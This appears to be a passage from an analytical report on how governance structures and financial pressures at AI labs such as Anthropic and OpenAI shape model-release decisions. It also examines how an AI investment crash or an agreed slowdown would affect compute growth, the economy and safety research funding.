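- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) says they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not also sit on the company's board, as Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains.

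On paper, OpenAI's rules are stricter than Anthropic's in some ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust elects four and the general vote elects three | The foundation |
| Who can order a delay | The chief executive or the board | The chief executive, the board or the foundation's safety committee |
| Who can reverse it | The chief executive or the board | The same, unless the safety committee ordered it |
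| What directors weigh on safety | The public benefit, shareholders' returns and the people affected | Only the mission |
| Who can enforce the duty to balance interests | Holders of $2 million of shares | Holders of 2% of the shares, while OpenAI stays private |

The attorneys general also supervise the foundation as a charity, so they can challenge how it uses its powers. Anthropic's trust has no comparable supervisor.

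Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, calls the mission-only rule a critical basis for the other protections. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen as saying that the foundation's control "is illusory" because nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to assert its authority in 2023, but its failure supports his doubts. The conditions also let most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board, so they would often be checking their own decisions.

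### Labs inside founder-controlled companies

Outside shareholders cannot force a release at most other leading American labs either. According to Webull, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta through special shares, and Elon Musk has similar shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes.

These companies have no trust or foundation that could restrain their founders. xAI was a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024. Google DeepMind negotiated for years for more independence from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. A founder at any of these companies could delay a model as freely as Anthropic's founders could, but could also release one even if everyone else at the company objected.

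Keeping this control does not seem to cost founders much money. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing. Companies with a single class did slightly worse than comparable ones. The control may not have caused the gains, because founders of promising companies may find it easier to demand extra votes. Still, investors are evidently willing to buy shares that give them little say.

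### Pressure that needs no vote

Investors can influence a lab through the terms of their contracts. Nolan (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Google could tie that money to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model and missed a target, it could lose funding when its sales were already disappointing.

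That pressure is now fairly small. Google bought about $10 billion of shares towards its commitment when Anthropic listed, and Zinner reports that only another $10 billion remained. AMD had promised to invest up to $5 billion and paid $2.5 billion at the listing. The rest depends on the delivery and installation of AMD's chips, so delaying a model release would have little effect on it.

Suppliers could also press Anthropic because it needs their chips. A supplier could offer its scarcest chips first to a lab that was growing faster. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a TSMC company bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the listing, and five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Amazon bought none at the time, but it already owned 14.6% of the company. Zinner points out that contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them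 as pressure.

A large shareholder's influence can also favour caution. In June, for example, Amazon's chief executive warned the White House about Anthropic's safeguards without needing a vote.

Lenders have the most power when a lab is short of cash. Broadcom guarantees part of Anthropic's chip debt and has also arranged to lend it money for chip rent through $42 billion of notes. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If it put off $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe $1.54 billion. The loans would give Anthropic time in a bad year, but it would need more revenue later to repay them.

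Employees have a direct financial interest in releases too. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on Anthropic's first day of trading. A delayed release that lowered the share price would reduce their wealth and make rivals' job offers more attractive. But some staff joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and might leave if the company cut corners.

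The founders also have a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $25.5 billion at the 30 November price of $106.45. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but a 10% fall in the price would still cost each of them about $500 million on the rest. Their special share protects them from other investors but does not remove their own financial stake, and only the trustees have none.

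The need to raise more money is a bigger problem for OpenAI, which in autumn 2026 was spending about twice what it earned. Its foundation can refuse an investor's demands, but it cannot make that investor put money into the next funding round. OpenAI's decision not to list its shares kept public shareholders out but did not reduce its need for new investment.

### Whether labs have room to refuse

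Defenders of founder control argue that a lab with enough cash can ignore these pressures. Anthropic's finances support their argument. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and its selling shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, for a total of $93.5 billion. The total exceeds the $81 billion first reported because the banks took up their option on extra shares. Zinner estimates that Anthropic will keep about $117 billion, including the proceeds from the suppliers' purchases.

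At the $1.1 billion a month assumed earlier, a three-month delay would cost $3.3 billion, or 3% of the money raised. Anthropic also has large compute bills, but on the earlier rough budget, its reserves could now cover the shortfall until about the end of 2030 even if revenue stopped growing. Shareholders cannot vote to make the company spend the money differently.

Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, before it had this money. In the same month, however, it dropped its promise to pause, saying that rivals would continue if it stopped. Neither founder control nor cash removes that concern. Anthropic had no public shareholders at the time, and the trust had not yet appointed a majority of the board.

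The defenders are therefore right that Anthropic could afford to refuse its investors in late 2026. OpenAI has stricter written rules on safety but much less financial freedom, so its foundation might find it harder to sustain a long delay. Neither the trust's directors nor OpenAI's safety committee is publicly known to have stopped a release that management wanted.

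## What a fall in AI investment would do to safety

AI investment could fall through a crash or an agreed slowdown. In a crash, investors and lenders stop providing money, and labs and cloud companies have to cut spending. In an agreed slowdown, labs or governments limit how fast models become more capable, while customers keep paying and labs still owe payments on their compute contracts. Either would probably delay more capable AI, but a crash would also weaken the companies that employ many of the people working on AI safety.

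Loans were already harder to get in autumn 2026. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. *Wall Street hits its limit on debt-fueled AI spending* (Mills, 2026) describes financiers openly doubting that the spending can pay off. But the $63 billion chip deal that Anthropic's suppliers announced later in October shows that lending had not stopped.

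### Who pays in a crash

A lab that could not raise money would first use up its reserves. Anthropic's reserves could last for years, while OpenAI, which lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter, would have to cut costs much sooner. If a lab then stopped paying for compute, its lenders and the suppliers that had guaranteed its debts would take the losses. Cloud companies that had bought chips for the lab would have to find new customers during a slump.

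Hoffman (2026) warns in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* that one failure in the industry's patchwork of loans, insurance policies and milestone payments can expose investors and insurers to losses. If a data centre opens late, for instance, the rent its lenders are relying on may arrive late too.

Private credit funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies by January 2026, almost 8% of all their loans, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). The average fund had only about 5% of its lending in AI, so losing half of that would cost it about 2.5% of its loans. But Aldasoro and colleagues expect private credit lending to AI companies to reach $300–600 billion by 2030, and Morgan Stanley forecasts that private credit will provide about $800 billion for data centres between 2025 and 2028.

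Lenders charge AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, which suggests they see only ordinary risks. But shareholders have paid prices that only extraordinary profits would justify. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the profits. Both groups could be right if AI companies have a small chance of failure and a good chance of enormous success, but that would leave little margin for results that fall short of expectations.

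Debt also makes a fall in property values more dangerous. According to an earlier draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), debt often covers 70–80% of the cost of buildings and power equipment. If a data centre cost $100 million, carried $75 million of debt and sold for $60 million in a slump, its owners would lose their entire $25 million. The lenders would lose $15 million, a fifth of what they had lent.

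Some of these losses would reach ordinary savers. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* describes pension funds, infrastructure investors and property trusts with claims on data centres. Insurers also hold some of the debt; Athene, for example, bought part of Anthropic's chip loan. But Princeton's finance centre notes that little is known about who bears the risk. A crash would hurt many households if pension funds and insurers bear it, while wealthier people would take more of the loss if private credit funds keep it.

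### How much the economy would lose

The data-centre buildout has raised US output by less than its size suggests, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve economic model to estimate how the economy would have developed if data-centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, investment exceeded that trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP in domestic spending. The total effect on GDP estimated with the model is about the same.

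The stock-market boom has also made households richer and more willing to spend. Including this extra spending raises the estimated effect to 0.6% of GDP and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If the data-centre boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. That would not be a recession, but Furman stresses that this is only one model.

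Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at household wealth. It cites an estimate that people spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar they lose in shares. A $3 trillion fall in the stock market would therefore reduce spending by $81 billion, about 0.25% of GDP. With consumption growing at 2.5% a year, the economy would probably keep growing.

At the same rate, a deeper fall that wiped out $10 trillion would reduce spending by about 0.8% of GDP. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) projects declines in consumption that are large by historical standards if the S&P 500 falls by 25%, 35% or 50%. It also finds that spending has become more sensitive to share prices over time.

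Past investment booms suggest that Furman's estimate could be too low. Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after such booms ended. The largest slowdown in their sample followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to GDP. Panic and uncertainty can stop companies from investing and lenders from lending, and a model fitted to ordinary times may not capture much of this effect.

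### What earlier busts left behind

| Boom | Size relative to the economy | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% of national income in 1847 | A network about three times as long as in 1844 |
| US railways, early 1870s | Nearly 5% of GDP at the peak | Track that later companies used and extended |
| US telecoms, late 1990s | 1.2% of GDP in 2000 | Fibre-optic cable, much of it unused for years |
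| Specialised AI computers, 1980s | About 0.01% of US GDP | Research ideas, but little useful hardware |
| AI data centres and computing equipment, 2026 | About 2.5% of US GDP | Not yet known |

Fortune (2026) gives the figure for American railways, which went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. The telecoms figure comes from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). Slok is chief economist at Apollo, which lends to AI projects. Furman's figure of 2.5% for the AI boom includes some computers and communications equipment that companies would have bought anyway.

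Van Nieuwerburgh compares averages over whole booms, which is fairer than comparing peaks. Investment in American railways averaged 2.4% of GDP from 1865 to 1890, and investment in telecoms averaged 0.8% from 1996 to 2003. If companies build what they have planned, investment in AI data centres will average 3.6% from 2025 to 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put that average at 2.8%, so the projection changes quickly with companies' plans.

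British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorised. But trains used the finished lines for generations. After the American telecoms bust, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and equipment makers such as Lucent lost money they had lent to customers. Internet companies later bought unused fibre cheaply. Slok calls the recession that followed the bust the mildest since the Second World War.

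AI chips lose their value much faster than track or fibre. If chips' performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, new ones will do about seven times as much work per dollar after five years. A company can store an old chip, but by the time demand recovers, it may not earn enough to pay for its electricity and space. Fibre lasts for decades, and owners can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of an AI campus's cost, so a long bust would leave useful buildings and power connections but waste most of the original investment.

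AI research has also survived two funding collapses. Britain cut its funding after a critical government-commissioned report in 1973, and the US military reduced its own around the same time. In the late 1980s, the market for specialised AI computers, worth about $500 million, collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines matched their performance. Small groups kept working on neural networks, which later became the basis of today's models. These cases suggest that a crash can delay AI for years without ending it. But AI earned little in those decades, while today's labs have many paying customers who would keep much of the industry going.

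### Who would use the cheap chips

A crash in spending would slow the growth of the world's compute but probably not shrink it for some time. Epoch AI points out that even flat spending keeps adding chips for years. Suppose that the world's compute triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, and reaches an index of 100 at the end of the year. If companies keep all their old chips and new ones improve by 49% a year, compute would grow as follows:

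| Spending on new chips after 2026 | Compute at the end of 2027 | Compute at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 70% a year | 270 | 700 |
| Stays flat | 200 | 350 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 150 | 220 |
| Falls by 90%, then stays flat | 110 | 125 |

An owner who has already paid for chips will usually rent them out at any price that covers the running costs, which are about a tenth of the full cost of a typical data centre. Rents could therefore fall a long way. If they fell by 80%, from $2.60 to 52 cents per H100-hour, a training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $58 million instead of $290 million.

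Many more companies could then afford such a training run, including some without safety staff. Many of these companies would also earn too little revenue to face the heaviest duties in California's AI law. If the leading labs had to slow down, companies that had fallen behind for lack of money could also catch up more easily.

Cheap chips would also help safety researchers. Universities, charities and government testing institutes could run experiments that only frontier labs can afford now, though they would still lack the labs' private training data and methods. How much the cost of renting chips fell would depend on the kind of crash. If lenders lost confidence while customers kept using AI, chips could stay expensive because few companies would be building new data centres.

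### Who would take over a failing lab

A larger technology company would probably want a failing lab's staff, models and computing contracts. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a lab that had raised $1.3 billion less than a year earlier. That summer Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI.

Suppliers could also take control of a lab's computing capacity without buying the lab. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, argues that guarantees "start to look like ownership" if AI revenue arrives late. Brinsa's example is Google's support for data-centre leases in Kentucky, which could give Google rights to the capacity. If Anthropic defaulted, Google could end up with data centres useful to its own AI business.

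Takeovers would leave fewer companies racing, which usually lowers the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But a hyperscaler that bought a failed lab would have more money for chips than the lab had, and it might not keep the lab's safety rules. None of the large technology companies has an equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. In a bankruptcy, the lab's models would be among the assets for sale, and the court would mainly try to recover money for creditors.

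Governments might step in to prevent this, especially if they considered a lab important for national security. In 2025, the White House rejected the idea of a federal bailout, but governments have changed their minds in emergencies. During the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the US government took majority stakes in the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors. A rescue would let a government demand stronger safety measures in return for its money, but it would also give the government a stake in the lab's profits.

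### Who pays in an agreed slowdown

Amodei says pacing AI does not mean halting training or technical progress. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay. A lab under a pacing agreement could keep selling its existing models and improving them gradually, but it would still have to pay for the compute it had ordered for faster growth.

Anthropic owes about $70 billion for compute and infrastructure in the twelve months after September 2026. On the earlier estimates, its research was using about $32 billion of compute a year. If regulators froze research at that level, and the whole commitment were for compute, about $38 billion of compute would be left for customers, nearly five times what they use now. At the first half's ratio of compute costs to sales, selling all of it would bring in about $250 billion a year, almost four times Anthropic's current revenue.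 Sales have recently grown faster than that, but they would probably grow more slowly without much better models.

Anthropic could use some of the spare chips for safety research, since it would be paying for them anyway. It could also rent them to others, or move part of the loss to its suppliers by ending some of its contracts. Its reserves would give it time to adjust. In this respect, an agreed slowdown would be much better for safety than a crash, because the lab would still have its staff, its customers and plenty of compute.

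Hsiao (2026) says in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a slowdown could even improve some labs' finances, since they have to pay for each new round of research while also building capacity for customers. Hsiao finds no public evidence that this benefit motivated the calls to slow down.

The greater danger is that an agreed slowdown could set off a crash. OpenAI depends on investors who expect rapid growth, and so do the companies building data centres for it. If investors decided that a slowdown had made such growth unrealistic, OpenAI could lose its funding before it could cut its costs. Introducing limits gradually would reduce this risk but would also let capabilities grow for longer. Labs may also be unable to arrange the details by themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

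### How long slower compute growth would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast. It uses METR's "time horizon", a measure of the length of software tasks that AI models can do. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.

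The forecast rests on a simple chain of reasoning:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute.
3. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments.

Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional:

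growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

Here γ measures how much a model's time horizon rises with training compute, and λ/β measures how much algorithms improve with more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95. With these values, ten times the research compute would lengthen the time horizon nearly eightfold.

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. Suppose that fourfold yearly growth in compute produces the historical seven-month doubling. The formula then gives these results:

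| Yearly growth in research compute | Time horizon doubles every | Time to go from one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold | 9 months | 3.2 years |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 5.1 years |
| 1.49-fold (flat spending, better chips) | 24 months | 8.9 years |

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its own spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that path, models would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than if the old trend had continued. Harder milestones would be delayed longer because labs would reach more of them after the slowdown began.

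As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in performance come mostly from compute. The results fitted the predicted relationship well over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. If that levelling-off is real, the delays would be longer. Two model families are limited evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

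The forecast also assumes that compute, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits progress. AI that automates research could make this assumption false by finding better algorithms with the same chips, as Amodei believes is starting to happen. If so, a compute slowdown would delay progress less than the table suggests. The slowdown would still help if experiments remained the bottleneck, since even very capable AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas.

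The measure is uncertain too. METR's time horizons come from 228 software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits other statistical models to the same data and questions how well the time horizons measure AI capabilities. A model could also become dangerous at hacking or biology without being able to do month-long software projects. The forecast is better evidence that slower compute growth would cause substantial delays than it is for the date of any milestone.

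### Whether the time would go to safety

The benefit of a delay depends on what people do with it. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, but he is assuming an agreed slowdown, in which labs have the money and staff to do it.

In a crash, struggling companies might cut safety teams that bring in no revenue. Companies have cut similar teams in past layoffs. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft disbanded an AI ethics team when it cut 10,000 jobs in early 2023. But Microsoft was very profitable and kept other staff working on responsible AI, so a lack of money does not explain its decision well.

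Cutting safety staff would save a frontier lab very little. Even at $1 million per person per year, the roughly 373 safety staff at four leading labs would cost less than $400 million a year in total. That is about 0.5% of what Anthropic alone owes for compute and infrastructure in the coming year. A lab in financial trouble would save more by taking compute away from safety research, and it could raise money faster by releasing a model early. Both would also be harder for outsiders to notice than layoffs.

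Safety charities could lose money as well, because much of their funding comes from technology fortunes. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did a fund that had committed about $160 million to various causes, including AI safety. The equity that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away was worth about $143 billion at the share price of 30 November. If the shares fell by 70%, the pledged equity would be worth about $100 billion less. Only part of that money would have gone to AI safety, but even a small part would be large compared with what the field spends now.

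A fall in AI investment might give safety researchers more time but less funding. If it doubled the time before AI reached some dangerous capability but halved the safety work done each year, researchers would have done the same amount of work by then as they would have without the fall. The extra years might still help, because governments need time to pass laws and some problems take a long time to understand however many people work on them.
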